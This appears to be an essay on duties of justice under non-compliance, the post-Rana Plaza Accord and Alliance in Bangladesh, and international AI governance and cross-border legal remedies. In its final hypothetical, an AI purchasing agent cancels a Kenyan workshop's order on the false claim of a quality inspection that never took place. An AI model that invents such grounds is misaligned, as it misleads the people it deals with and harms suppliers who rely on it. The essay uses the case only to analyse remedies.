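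When Ebola reached Liberia in 2014, the public health system could not stop it from spreading, and help from the World Health Organization came slowly. The tire company Firestone owned a vast rubber plantation there and ran a hospital for 80,000 people, including employees, their families and some neighbors. Butler reports in *Corporations as Semi-States* that the company responded much more effectively than the state.

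Firestone did a state's work for a while in one part of the country. A family a day's drive from the plantation got nothing from this, and patients could not vote out the hospital's managers. A company can also make a weak state weaker, for instance by hiring nurses away from public clinics. The government still has a duty to build the capacity it lacks, so a firm that steps in should at least avoid making that harder.

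Williams doubts that being able to help is enough to create a duty. He imagines a crowd outside a burning building with people trapped inside. A firefighter should go in first because it is his job. If no firefighter is there, the crowd would probably look to the strongest person or to someone with emergency training. Then they learn that one of them started the fire, and they want her to go in first, but she uses a wheelchair and can't carry anyone out.

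Her case shows why capacity has to count. But if nothing else counted, Williams says, responsibility would fall on a person who had saved carefully and not on one who had wasted everything, even if the second had helped to cause the injustice. It would also fall on almost everyone, since nearly anybody can contribute a little, and then nobody would feel obliged to start. He therefore combines capacity with participation in the injustice. A manufacturer that buys a third of a country's cocoa, and has helped to keep growers poor, would be among the first responsible for acting once the growers' government had failed them. A shopper who buys its chocolate would come much later in the order.

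In *The agents of justice*, Hickey, Meijers and colleagues (2021) give a longer list of grounds, which largely matches Gunnemyr's but includes a person's role. They also distinguish responsibility from commitment. For example, the activist Greta Thunberg may have no special responsibility for a country's emissions but is committed to reducing them, while the country's government may be responsible but not care.

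In *Agents of Justice*, Dryzek and Tanasoca (2021) call O'Neill's account incomplete because it overlooks the obstacles to applying abstract principles in real situations. In an epidemic, for example, the managers of a company hospital might agree that every life counts equally and still not know whether the last bed should go to a worker or a neighbor, or who has the right to decide.

### A fair share and no more

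If the agents who should act first refuse, many philosophers turn to what Rawls called the natural duty of justice. It binds people whether or not they have agreed to it, and it requires them to support just institutions and help create those that don't exist yet. Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, argues that this duty requires surprisingly little of people when others do not comply, and that it may require nothing where injustice is worst.

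Valentini's argument relies on the idea that if one person has a duty of justice to another, the second has a right to what the first must do. The second person may demand it, and he or a third party may force the first to do it if necessary. Valentini also holds that principles of distributive justice apply to institutions first. If taxes on the rich are too low, a rich woman's duty of justice is to do her fair share of the work of changing the tax law, which is what she would have to do if everyone else did theirs. Justice does not require her to start sending money to poorer people on her own initiative.

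Valentini tests this on an imaginary university that is good overall, but whose contracts are so rigid that nobody can cover for an absent colleague. It occasionally cancels a class or returns marks long after the deadline, which slightly violates the students' rights. About 70 percent of the staff campaign for better contracts, while the rest ignore the problem. The 70 percent could win with some extra effort.

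It would be good if they made that effort, and Valentini allows that they may even be morally required to. But she denies that they owe it to the students. If the reform fails, the students can complain to the university, and especially to the 30 percent. They should thank a lecturer who has campaigned all year if she campaigns harder, but it would be odd for them to tell her that she is violating their rights if she doesn't.

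A different job description would change this. At a university where everyone understands that colleagues cover for one another, Tom, a professor, does not go to a meeting about reforming the marking system. Sam, from the same department, has to go in his place. Sam does more than his fair share, but he owes it to the students because covering for Tom is part of his role. Contracts can have the same effect. Valentini thinks citizenship can too, in countries where people expect one another to take an active part in public life. She suspects that the United Kingdom, where people put more emphasis on private life, is not one of them.

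Valentini argues that higher stakes make a duty weightier but do not show that anyone has a right to its performance. She is answering the objection that a few late essays may seem too trivial to support a general conclusion, and that justice would surely require some extra effort from the 70 percent if it would lift people out of severe poverty. She agrees that people who have done their share must do more in that case, but she bases this on beneficence, the duty to benefit others with one's own resources. Beneficence includes the humanitarian duties that Nagel accepts. If political reform is clearly the best way to help the poor, beneficence requires people to work for it. Someone who has done her share might therefore have to spend another evening campaigning, although the people she is helping could not demand it.

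### When doing one's share is pointless

The duty shrinks further when most people refuse to do their part. In another of Valentini's examples, John is a British shopkeeper who believes that his country is unjust. His fair share would be to give part of his income to campaigns for social justice, but he would then have to put off refurbishing his shop and would lose business. Reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and John can be virtually certain that it won't get one. Valentini thinks it would be wasteful and unfair to insist that he pay anyway, and that he has no duty of justice to contribute when the others won't.

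She adds three qualifications, which make it harder to use this as an excuse.

John must have good grounds, not just doubts, for thinking that his contribution is pointless. He should also signal that he is willing to do his share, unless it is obvious that nobody will join in. Otherwise the people of a town could all be willing to help but stay at home because each believed the others were unwilling.

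People who helped cause an injustice may have to act even if they can't change anything. Valentini says they can be required to campaign with no chance of success if campaigning is the most credible way to express regret. Suppose a company lobbied against labor inspections, and the inspectorate has closed for good. On this view, the company might have to support a doomed bill to reopen it, but a firm that had never lobbied would not.

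Because John hasn't paid his share of the campaign, beneficence requires him to give more than £200 to Oxfam. Giving that much would have been a considerable sacrifice if he had paid, but he can easily afford it with the money he saved. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that saves money because its competitors refuse to pay for a common scheme, in which case the firm could not simply count that money as extra profit.

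Valentini then gives two examples about creating global institutions. In the first, Denmark fails to do its share, and the United States could make up the difference at little extra cost and save many lives. She thinks the United States may have a duty of beneficence to do so, but not a duty of justice, because no global body gives states a role that includes covering for one another. In the second, a small country sets money aside for a global authority and postpones repairs at home. Its partners then pull out, and the money is wasted. If the small country had known this would happen, it would have had no duty to contribute.

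### The couple in the cave

A couple is exploring a cave when a boulder rolls down and blocks the entrance. Some tourists are having a picnic outside. Together they could easily move the boulder, but anyone who tried without the others would fail and might make things worse. None of them is willing to help, and each knows the others are unwilling. A local team frees the couple hours later, but by then lack of oxygen has damaged their brains.

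Valentini adapts this case from the philosopher David Estlund and concludes that none of the tourists violated a duty to help with the rescue. Each had a duty to push only if the others would push too, and they wouldn't. The tourists do not form an organized group that could be held responsible in place of the individuals. The result is a normative gap, a situation that is unjust although no existing agent has a duty of justice to correct it.

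Valentini thinks global injustice may contain such gaps. When a capable state treats its citizens unjustly, they can at least blame the state, even if no individual has to do much about it. There is no comparable agent to blame for injustice in the world as a whole. Valentini says blaming the United Nations for the lack of global justice would be like blaming a two-year-old for failing to lift a piano.

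In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, Goodin (2012) gives a different answer about cases like the cave. He accepts that other people's refusal can excuse someone, but only if she is genuinely willing to do her part. If one tourist gets up and asks the others to help, and they stay on their blanket, she has an excuse. If none of the tourists is willing, they cannot all use one another's refusal as an excuse.

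Valentini agrees that the tourists are bad people. She compares each of them to Jack, who would let a child drown if saving her took any trouble, but who never comes across a drowning child. Jack lacks virtue, but he hasn't failed to rescue anyone. But the comparison is not very close. Nobody suffers because of Jack's character, whereas the couple in the cave need help from these particular tourists, and each tourist's unwillingness is part of what makes it pointless for the others to try. It seems more natural to say that each tourist had a duty to be ready to push, and that all of them failed in it.

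The cave example also depends on the tourists knowing exactly what the others will do, which is rare outside such examples. A government deciding whether to support a new court, or a firm deciding whether to pay for inspections, usually has to guess, and Valentini's own requirement to signal willingness then applies. A large firm's offer may also change what its competitors do. Valentini grants something similar about countries when she says that pointlessness is a more plausible excuse for those with less influence than China or the United States.

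### Taking up the slack

Liam Murphy and David Miller, like Valentini, think there is something unfair about requiring people to do more because others do less. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, argues against them, using the example of refugees. At the time, the United Nations counted 25.4 million refugees. Developing regions hosted 85 percent of those under the UN refugee agency's mandate, and the least developed countries alone hosted a third. Many richer states were taking in fewer than any reasonable calculation would assign them.

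On what Stemplowska calls the conservative view, each agent's share is fixed at the outset and does not change when others fail to do theirs. She tests this view with a case in which ten children are drowning in a lake and ten adults are on the shore, so that each adult's fair share is to save one child. One adult then saves all ten without any sacrifice. If shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still have a duty to save a child, although no children are left in the water. Defenders of the view could reply that the duty ends when nobody can carry it out, but they would then be conceding her point that what a person must do depends on what remains to be done after others have acted.

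Stemplowska also argues that it makes little sense to help only with needs that no wrongdoer has caused. Anyone who has a duty to help a child orphaned by an earthquake surely has a duty to help a child orphaned by murder. Refugees exist largely because someone failed to do their duty, so it would be hard even to define the share of help each party would owe them if everyone did their duty.

Her positive argument covers only people in dire need. She thinks only an unreasonable burden can excuse someone from helping them, and that unfairness between helpers does not by itself make a burden unreasonable. Suppose a country could manage 12,000 refugees if that were its fair share. It can still manage 12,000 if its fair share is 8,000 and the rest have come because a neighbor closed its border. Only the neighbor, not the refugees, has treated the country unfairly.

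The philosopher Anja Karnein's defense of taking up the slack centers on the distinction between what people owe to those who need help and how they stand toward others who share the duty. Their position relative to the others can be thoroughly unfair without changing what they owe to those in need. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) argues that people who fail to do their part wrong both the victims and whoever does it for them. The helpers can complain of this second wrong, which Finley calls burden dumping. It would give the country with 12,000 refugees grounds to seek payment from its neighbor, which is a better remedy than sending 4,000 people away.

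These arguments are weaker against Valentini than against Murphy. She already accepts that a share can shrink to nothing when other people's refusal makes it pointless, and that beneficence can require more than a share. She claims only that nobody has a right to the extra. Her main disagreement with Stemplowska is over whether severe need can create a right without a contract or a role. Stemplowska thinks refugees are entitled to help even from states that had no part in driving them out. Valentini replies that an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights. That is true, but it doesn't show that refusing help in cases of dire need violates no rights. Many people would say that a child drowning in a shallow pond has a right to be pulled out by the only adult nearby, even a stranger. If so, it is hard to see why she should lose that right because the adult has already saved another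 child whom somebody else should have saved.

### What the victim can demand

Valentini illustrates the practical difference with two cases. In the first, Carl is disabled and has paid Jenny's company to deliver the meals he completely depends on. The food is morally already his, so he can demand it, and the state may force Jenny to deliver it. In the second, Carl is a malnourished stranger in a country Jenny is visiting. She would be wrong to ignore him, but the food is hers. Valentini says he can at most beg for it, and should be grateful if he gets it.

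Carl is equally hungry in both stories, but as a customer he has a kind of control that he lacks as a stranger. Beneficence usually leaves the helper some choice about whom to help and how, so Jenny could give to a clinic in the next town instead, and the stranger could not accuse her of giving away something of his. Nelson Mandela was objecting to this kind of dependence when he said in London in 2005 that overcoming poverty is "not a gesture of charity". Valentini broadly agrees, but she thinks people who do the share that others have failed to do will often still be making a charitable gesture.

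The two views differ less about force, since both can support forcing a bystander to make a second rescue to save a life. Stemplowska thinks the duty to take up the slack is always enforceable. Valentini thinks forcing people to be beneficent always wrongs them to some degree but can be justified when lives are at stake. On her view, whoever forces the bystander should apologize to him afterward, and ideally the people who refused to make the first rescue should compensate him.

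A victim whose need is less severe may lose much more. Valentini assumes, for simplicity, that justice requires only eliminating absolute deprivation. Beneficence then has the same aim and can fill most of the gap that justice leaves. If justice also requires fair terms, as Ronzoni and Young believe, beneficence is a poor substitute. A cocoa farmer who eats well enough but has to accept a contract that no fair law would enforce is not an obvious candidate for charity. If she can't claim better terms as a matter of justice, she may have no grounds for asking for them.

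Beneficence also fits awkwardly with acting for someone else, because it concerns one's own resources. A purchasing agent who pays the farmer extra, like the manager who wanted to pay more for shirts, is being kind with her employer's money. She is still free to give from her own salary.

Valentini's point about contracts and roles offers the farmer a more reliable route. Suppose several chocolate makers promise the growers' cooperative that they will pay for an inspector and that, if one stops paying, the rest will cover its share. The growers then have a right to the full amount, and they can demand it from firms that have already paid their own share. Before the agreement, they could only hope that the remaining firms would be generous if one dropped out.

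## What clothing brands did in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In May 2013, several dozen clothing brands made a promise of this kind to unions representing garment workers in Bangladesh. Three weeks earlier, Rana Plaza, a building outside Dhaka that housed several garment factories, had collapsed. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. The collapse killed at least 1,134 people and injured thousands, according to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024).

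In the year before the collapse, labor organizations had identified at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries from accidents in the industry. Boudreau traces the disasters of 2012 and 2013 to decades of rapid growth combined with weak state institutions. Labor law fell short of international standards, and unions rarely bargained with employers. Clothing also made up about four-fifths of the country's exports, which gave the government a reason to be lenient with factory owners.

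The government amended the labor law in July 2013 under intense foreign pressure. The amendment required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step toward collective bargaining. The government then took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and did little to enforce them.

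### The standard for firms where states fail

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, already addressed firms in this position. They give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights. A company has this responsibility even if the state neglects its own duty, and may have to do more than obey local law.

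What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. If its own conduct causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help provide a remedy. If a supplier causes the harm and the company's only connection is buying the supplier's goods, it should use its influence over the supplier. If it has too little influence, it should try to gain more, for instance by joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing how leaving would affect people.

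A retailer contributes to the harm if it changes an order late, knowing that this will force a night shift. If its supplier ignores cracks in a wall, the retailer may only be linked to the harm, but it still has to do something about the wall. The Principles are not a treaty, and they don't require firms to take over factory inspection. O'Neill goes further, arguing that capable firms should do more for justice where states are weak.

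### How the Accord worked

In 2013, clothing brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, a five-year contract. The International Accord's official history, *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, lists 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions among the first signatories. *Thirteen years on* (2026), by IndustriALL, one of the two federations, puts the number of brands at 43. By July 2015 there were 220 brands. Neither the factory owners nor the government of Bangladesh was a party to the contract.

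Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with inspections unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing by the inspector. The inspector had to publish each report within six weeks. If a building needed repairs, the brands had to make the factory carry them out on a fixed schedule and keep paying its workers for up to six months while it was closed. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay. A brand had to stop buying from any supplier that kept refusing to cooperate.

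Each brand helped pay for the inspections in proportion to how much clothing it bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Factories were responsible for repairs, but brands had to agree on commercial terms that made the repairs affordable. Brands could also offer loans or pay for the work themselves. The requirement on commercial terms limited how far a purchasing agent could favor its principal, the brand. The agent could still ask for a discount, but not one so large that the factory couldn't afford fire doors.

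If a union thought a brand had broken the agreement, it could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal the decision to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitration award.

Nagel doubted that voluntary agreements could provide assurance on a large scale without a sovereign. The Accord is a partial counterexample, because brands from many countries bound themselves to the same rules and could see what the others had promised. But it relied on courts in the brands' home countries, so the brands were extending institutions that already worked elsewhere, which is easier than doing without institutions.

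### The Alliance

Several US retailers refused to sign the Accord. Boudreau says they objected to the unions' participation and to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap, Target and J.C. Penney, the store in Young's example. The Alliance covered 600 to 700 factories and 1.21 million workers.

The Alliance could be as strict with factories as the Accord. It required building inspections, repairs and training, and a factory that failed to comply lost the business of all 29 members. It suspended 179 factories this way. But its members had not given unions the right to take them to arbitration, so workers' representatives had much less power over a brand that neglected its own responsibilities.

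### What changed in the factories

By April 2026, IndustriALL counted more than 48,000 inspections under the Accord and its successors, a repair rate of 81 percent, and 1,831 complaints that workers had resolved. The complaints covered forced overtime, harassment and denial of maternity benefits as well as dangerous buildings, and some workers got their jobs back. But updates published with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* show that, in the same month, the body that runs the current agreement acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had not finished their repairs. Both organizations have a stake in the program, and their totals measure its activity, not how many deaths it prevented.

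Research on workers' pay gives a more mixed picture. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses six rounds of Bangladesh's Labor Force Survey and a method called synthetic control. This method combines groups that a reform did not reach, such as workers in other industries, and weights them so that together they match the affected group before the reform. Any difference that appears afterward is the estimated effect.

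In a column about the study, Bossavie and colleagues report that working conditions improved. Women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and so did the likelihood of having a formal work contract. These are the combined effects of several changes, including a higher minimum wage, the brands' inspections and buyers' growing reluctance to let suppliers subcontract to smaller factories. The fall in wages therefore doesn't show that the Accord itself made workers poorer. It is still worrying, because a factory that has to pay for repairs while its customers hold prices down may save on wages. The Accord's clause on affordable terms should have prevented this, but we can't tell from a survey of workers whether the brands honored it.

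### A randomized trial of enforcement

Boudreau's trial tested one part of what the brands did. The Alliance had decided to make its suppliers obey the neglected law on safety committees, and it introduced the program in batches. Within each batch, Boudreau randomly chose half the factories to start right away while the others waited. In all, 41 factories started early and 43 waited, and together they employed nearly 92,000 people.

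Almost all the factories already had a committee on paper, because the Alliance had checked for one before admitting them to the trial. But 10 percent of the committees had never met, and another 16 percent had met only once. The Alliance trained four members of each committee for two days and approved a plan for its work. It then checked by email, phone and visits for six months that the committee was following the plan. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension.

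A few months into the program, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the waiting factories, and an index of safety conditions and awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.) In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 percent. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones, possibly because workers were reporting more of them. Boudreau found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs to pay for the changes, and no clear effect on productivity.

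Compliance was still higher four or five months later, after the close monitoring had ended, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The benefits also depended on how well managers ran the factory. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction.

The Alliance helped pay for the trial but had no right to review the results before Boudreau circulated them. The results are good evidence that buyers can make a neglected law more effective, although the effects were small. They are weaker evidence about the Alliance as a whole, because the waiting factories faced the same building inspections and the same threat of suspension if they failed to make repairs. The trial also couldn't test whether safety committees prevent disasters, since none of the factories had a fatal accident while it was running. The threat of losing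 orders can make an owner hold meetings, but he won't learn how to run a factory well from it.

### From the first Accord to 2026

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its members joined a successor called Nirapon. Brands and unions extended the Accord in 2018, and a Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, later took over its work in the factories. Brands, unions and factory owners govern the council together. In 2021, unions and campaigners warned that it would not hold individual brands to the same binding obligations, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months*. After further talks, brands and unions signed a new binding agreement that year, the International Accord, and they renewed it in 2023.

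By September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories, the most in its history. According to the Accord, they buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The overall agreement renews automatically for another three years, but the part that covers Bangladesh needs new negotiations to continue past December 31, 2026. IndustriALL wants it to cover more, and its general secretary has said brands might try to weaken it.

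### Whether the brands had to act together

Young thought people could meet their responsibility for structural injustice only by joining with others, and building safety fits her view well. A brand that buys a tenth of a factory's output has little reason to pay for a new staircase that also benefits competitors buying from the same factory, and the owner can survive losing that brand's orders. Many large brands were already monitoring their suppliers separately before 2013, and this didn't prevent the Rana Plaza collapse. When many customers demanded the same repairs, an owner who refused stood to lose far more business.

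A large buyer doesn't always need to wait for a coalition, though, to enforce rules that its suppliers can afford to follow. Boudreau describes research by Amengual and Distelhorst on Gap's code of conduct for suppliers. They found that a failing audit grade improved a factory's compliance if Gap also threatened to order less from it.

Once a joint agreement exists, a brand can no longer excuse itself by saying that it would pay its share if others did too. According to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026), more than 100 brands had signed the renewed agreement for Pakistan, but four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they did not intend to. Those four may have had other reasons, but they could not credibly claim that other brands were unwilling to sign.

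### Whether private enforcement displaced the state

To avoid replacing the government, the brands and unions that wrote the Accord tied their program to Bangladesh's own plan for fire safety and expected the safety inspector to help the labor ministry improve its inspections. The Alliance's program on safety committees enforced a Bangladeshi law. Pressure on brands can also lead a government to act. Boudreau cites a study by Harrison and Scorse, who found that campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok led Indonesia to raise its minimum wages.

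Bangladesh's state inspectorate now sometimes closes dangerous factories. In July 2026 it halted production at three over concerns about building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). But for years the Accord and the Alliance oversaw many aspects of safety in 60 to 70 percent of the industry, leaving the government responsible for the rest. People outside the private programs remained exposed. A fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people trapped by locked exits. The International Accord's program did not cover the site, and as far as the Accord knew, none of its brands had listed it as a supplier.

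This doesn't prove that private enforcement displaced the state, because nobody knows how hard the government would have tried without it. The government might have done even less if foreign buyers had left. But thirteen years after the collapse, safety in much of the industry still depends partly on whether foreign companies choose to renew a contract.

### Who had no say

Unions had as many votes as brands on the Accord's steering committee, but few garment workers had a union at work. Only about 5 percent of the waiting factories in Boudreau's trial had one at the start, so the unions were negotiating for many people who had never chosen them. The Alliance often found that factories had not democratically formed the other bodies meant to represent workers, and it worked with brands to arrange new elections.

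Factory owners had to carry out the repairs but had only an advisory role under the original Accord. Some later brought legal challenges that threatened the Accord's ability to operate. Owners now help govern the RMG Sustainability Council, which is fairer to them but gives them some influence over the people who inspect their factories. Workers at small subcontractors had even less say. If buyers avoided these subcontractors because they were hard to inspect, their workers could lose their jobs to a reform meant to protect garment workers.

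The Accord also did not address wages. In November 2026, thousands of garment workers demanded an increase in the monthly minimum wage from 12,500 taka, about $98, to 30,000. Police used tear gas, stun grenades and batons against them (ABC News, *Police in Bangladesh clash with garment workers demanding higher minimum wages*, 2026). Two industry bodies called for the release of union leaders arrested that week (Lawler, *Bangladesh wage dispute erupts as union leaders arrested*, 2026). A government-appointed board then set the minimum at 17,000 taka, a little over half of what the workers had demanded (Singsit, *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands*, 2026).

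Brands and unions had planned to let workers also use the safety complaints system for disputes over pay, overtime and contracts, but by February 2026 the expansion was on hold. Even the expanded system would mostly have helped workers claim what they were already owed by law or contract. A brand can comply fully with the safety agreement and still use the workers' weak bargaining position to get a low price.

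## Which public rules reach AI agents across borders

The Accord could hold clothing brands to their promises because courts in the brands' home countries would enforce an arbitration award. People who deal with a foreign company's AI agent may also need a court or a regulator. By December 2026, governments had created or proposed several international arrangements for AI.

The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the European Union, has an AI treaty. The European Union has the AI Act, a law that also covers many foreign companies. UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, has written a model law for contracts made by software. The British government has proposed an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies.

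| | Whom it binds at the end of 2026 | What a person harmed abroad can do | Power to enforce a decision | Rules on sharing gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Send comments or register to attend | None | None, though "AI divides" are a topic for discussion |
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody until it enters into force | Nothing yet | None of its own | A general duty to work against inequality, within existing obligations |
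| EU AI Act | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Complain to a regulator | Fines, orders and inspections | None |
| UNCITRAL model law | Nobody until a legislature enacts it | Rely on it in court where the law that governs the contract includes it | National courts only | None |
| British "Manchester Compact" | Nobody, since it is a proposal | Nothing | None | None |

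### Advice and discussion

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to report each year on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two. They serve until February 2029 in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. According to IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, the panel warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth. The panel has no power to make governments respond.

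It presents its reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that all member states may take part and that companies, academics and civil society groups may register. The United Nations (2026) counted more than 1,500 written submissions before the first session. An association of Kenyan furniture makers could send one about how foreign purchasing agents treat its members. But the Dialogue, which the United Nations describes as a platform for discussion, has no power to investigate the complaint or order anyone to pay.

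The British plan is at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check the developers, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

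G20 agreements are political commitments that courts do not enforce. If governments later wrote the guardrails into law, incident reports might help a victim find out what an agent did, which can be the hardest part of a claim. But the guardrails cover safety and control, not compensation or fair terms between an agent's principal and the people the agent deals with.

### A treaty that is not in force

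The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but by late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it.

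The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

Only the Council's members, the EU and states that helped negotiate the convention may sign it. No African country took part in the negotiations, so none can sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council can invite other states to join, but every existing party has to agree.

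The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party decides whether to apply the convention's principles to other companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has promised other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act to companies that market or use AI in the EU.

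Legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating private companies only indirectly. They also chose a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves governments to decide how to carry them out. An ordinary convention would have imposed more concrete duties and given rights to individuals. According to the study that first suggested a framework convention, more states were likely to accept one, and detailed duties could be premature and hinder innovation.

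Stoyanova thinks obligations can be worded generally without being weak. She expects the principles to help develop human rights standards, and the European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets its own. That could help someone in Europe if a government's AI system wrongly refuses them a benefit. It would do much less for a Kenyan supplier, because the court hears complaints against European governments, usually from people on their territory.

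When the convention takes effect, parties will have to let people complain to a competent authority about matters the convention covers and provide remedies for human rights violations, as far as their existing obligations require. No international court will hear cases under it, and parties that disagree about its meaning are to negotiate. One article comes closer to distributive justice than anything in the other arrangements. It requires measures against inequality that aim at "fair, just and equitable outcomes", but only in line with the parties' existing human rights obligations.

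### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act binds a company in Texas that sells an AI system to customers in France. The Act applies globally to those that place AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It also covers businesses in the EU that use AI, and foreign businesses if people in the EU use their systems' output.

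Many of the EU AI Act's duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for areas such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Bans on certain practices and duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, and two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

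In the same amendments, the European Union made its AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. An AI lab that sells its own agent therefore answers to the AI Office, while a business that only uses the agent normally answers to a national authority. The Office can demand access to a system and inspect premises in the EU, with help from the police if necessary. It can also fine companies and impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of their average daily income or turnover for each day they fail to comply.

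The European Union's inspectors have no right to enter an office in San Francisco, but a company that earns a fifth of its income in Europe has a strong reason to cooperate. It may also give all its customers the European version of its product, because maintaining two versions costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It can improve the software that people in Kenya deal with, but they have no right to the improvement, and the company can withdraw it.

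Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain, and the Act does not require them to live in the EU. Unlike a lawsuit for damages, a complaint could cost a company millions without compensating the victim, because the AI Office's fines go into the EU budget.

### A model law for contracts made by software

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without requiring a person to review or intervene, including one that does not always behave predictably. The reason for such a law, according to the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, is that uncertainty about the legal effect of automation can hold back digital trade.

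A model law is a text that legislatures may copy, change or ignore. This one may still spread widely. The UN Information Service (2024) reports that over a hundred jurisdictions have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce.

Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, and an automated system's actions are normally attributed to whoever uses it. The user can't escape a contract just because the result was a surprise. But the other side is not entitled to rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user did not expect. If an agent offers a €9,000 machine for €9, for example, the buyer probably can't insist on the sale. The model law does not require an ordinary price to be fair.

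### A canceled order

Suppose a furniture importer in Germany uses an AI purchasing agent that an American company sells and runs on its own model. The agent emails Wanjiru, who owns a workshop in Kenya, and orders 300 stools at €40 each, made to the importer's drawings. She spends €7,000 on timber and wages. Two weeks before delivery, the agent cancels the order, claiming that the stools failed a quality inspection that never took place. The importer blames the software and refuses to pay.

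Wanjiru's best claim is against the importer for breach of contract. EU rules allow people from anywhere in the world to sue a company in the member state where it is based, so a German court would hear her case. If the parties had not chosen a law, the court would generally apply the law of the seller's country, which is Kenya. Whether Kenya had enacted the model law would then matter, and Germany's position would make little difference. Wanjiru has a good argument even without the model law, since the importer chose to let software place its orders. If she won, the court could have money taken from the importer's bank account.

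Getting that far is difficult, and not many workshop owners would risk the expense for €7,000. She would need a German lawyer and translations, and she would have to pay court fees in advance. Because she lives outside the EU, the importer could usually make her put up security for its legal costs, which she would owe if she lost.

A Kenyan court might take the case and would be easier for Wanjiru to use. But the importer has no property in Kenya, so she would have to take the judgment to Germany. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, a German court generally enforces a foreign judgment for money only if the foreign court had jurisdiction by German standards and would enforce a similar German judgment. If her judgment failed either test, she would have to start again in Germany.

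An arbitration award would be easier to enforce. Kenya, Germany and the United States all belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts enforce foreign awards. The unions that signed the Accord had negotiated this kind of protection for themselves. Wanjiru accepted an order by email with no arbitration clause. An arbitrator's fees could also use up much of what she was owed.

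Suing the American developer is less promising. She has no contract with it, and American courts are reluctant to let people without one recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. She would also have to show that the fault lay in the developer's product and not in the importer's instructions, and the records that could settle this belong to the two companies. An American court can order a company to hand over evidence for a foreign case, but she would need a second lawyer to request the order. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a business's lost income.

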